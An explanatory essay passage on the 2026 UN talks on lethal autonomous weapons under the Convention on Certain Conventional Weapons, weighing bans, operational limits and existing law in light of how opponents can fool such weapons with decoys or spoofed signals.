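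### The decision in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts, known as the GGE on LAWS (for "lethal autonomous weapons systems"), spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

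GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025, December draft) would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggests limiting the types of target and the duration, area and number of engagements. It also calls for states to conduct tests and legal reviews, repeat the reviews after significant changes, and reduce automation bias.

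Despite this detail, the draft does not mention an opponent who tries to deceive the weapon. It calls for "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments, which may or may not include decoys. Under a set of 2019 principles from the same process, states should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, but a physical decoy involves neither.

The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called the result monumental, according to the United Nations transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Turkey stated, also in a United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard,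 so the consensus left open what the text requires.

On 21 November, the member states gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states postponed deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed a mandate for one. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

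### Prohibition, limits or existing law

The UN and the ICRC want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and autonomous weapons that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The objection to weapons that target people is partly the moral one that they reduce a human life to sensor data. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* also stresses that a weapon's users may not know whom or what it will strike.

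Deception strengthens the case for both bans. An opponent can make a weapon unpredictable even if it behaved well in every test. Mistakes about people are especially serious. Telling a fighter from a civilian may depend on what someone is doing or whether they are trying to surrender, and a person's outline in an infrared image rarely shows this. Supporters add that a clear ban is easier to apply than a case-by-case judgement made in secret.

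The main difficulty with banning unpredictable weapons is deciding which ones to include. If Holland Michel is right that every autonomous weapon has failures nobody can foresee, a strict reading of such a ban would prohibit all of them, including guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. The draft's narrower wording avoids this, because a gun can have unforeseeable faults and still be unable to cause much harm. Inspectors would also struggle to verify a ban on weapons that target people without approval, since the only difference between a permitted drone and a prohibited one may be a software setting.

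Some limits on targets, places and duration work even when nobody knows the weapon's failure rate. Suppose an opponent discovers a trick that fools a turret every time and presents it with 50 false targets. The turret may fire 50 times if it has no limit, but only three times if it must stop after three engagements and wait for a person. A mechanical stop that keeps the gun from turning towards a village also works even if the camera is completely deceived.

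Other limits are easier to defeat. A rule that a weapon may attack only tanks depends on the classification that the opponent is trying to falsify. A drone that relies on satellite navigation to stay inside a permitted area can leave it if someone spoofs the signal. The limit of three engagements would also let three cheap decoys stop the turret from firing until a person intervened. Air defence crews facing hundreds of drones could hardly accept that, but they could accept limits on direction, height or speed.

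Governments that prefer existing law argue that it already covers every weapon, whatever the technology. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Existing law also adapts to each situation, whereas a treaty might fix definitions that soon go out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that some American defence leaders think the United States may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

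This position relies on states testing honestly and investigating their own mistakes. ThePrint reports that In den Bosch said other governments want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability, because the present law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Deception makes those gaps more serious because an owner can blame the enemy for a wrongful shooting, the enemy can deny using deception, and the test results that might show whether the owner knew of the weakness are usually secret.

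The experts who meet from 2027 could require states to test autonomous weapons against people trying to deceive them. The United States already requires this of its own forces, so it would have little reason to object to the principle, though it might reject a binding rule.
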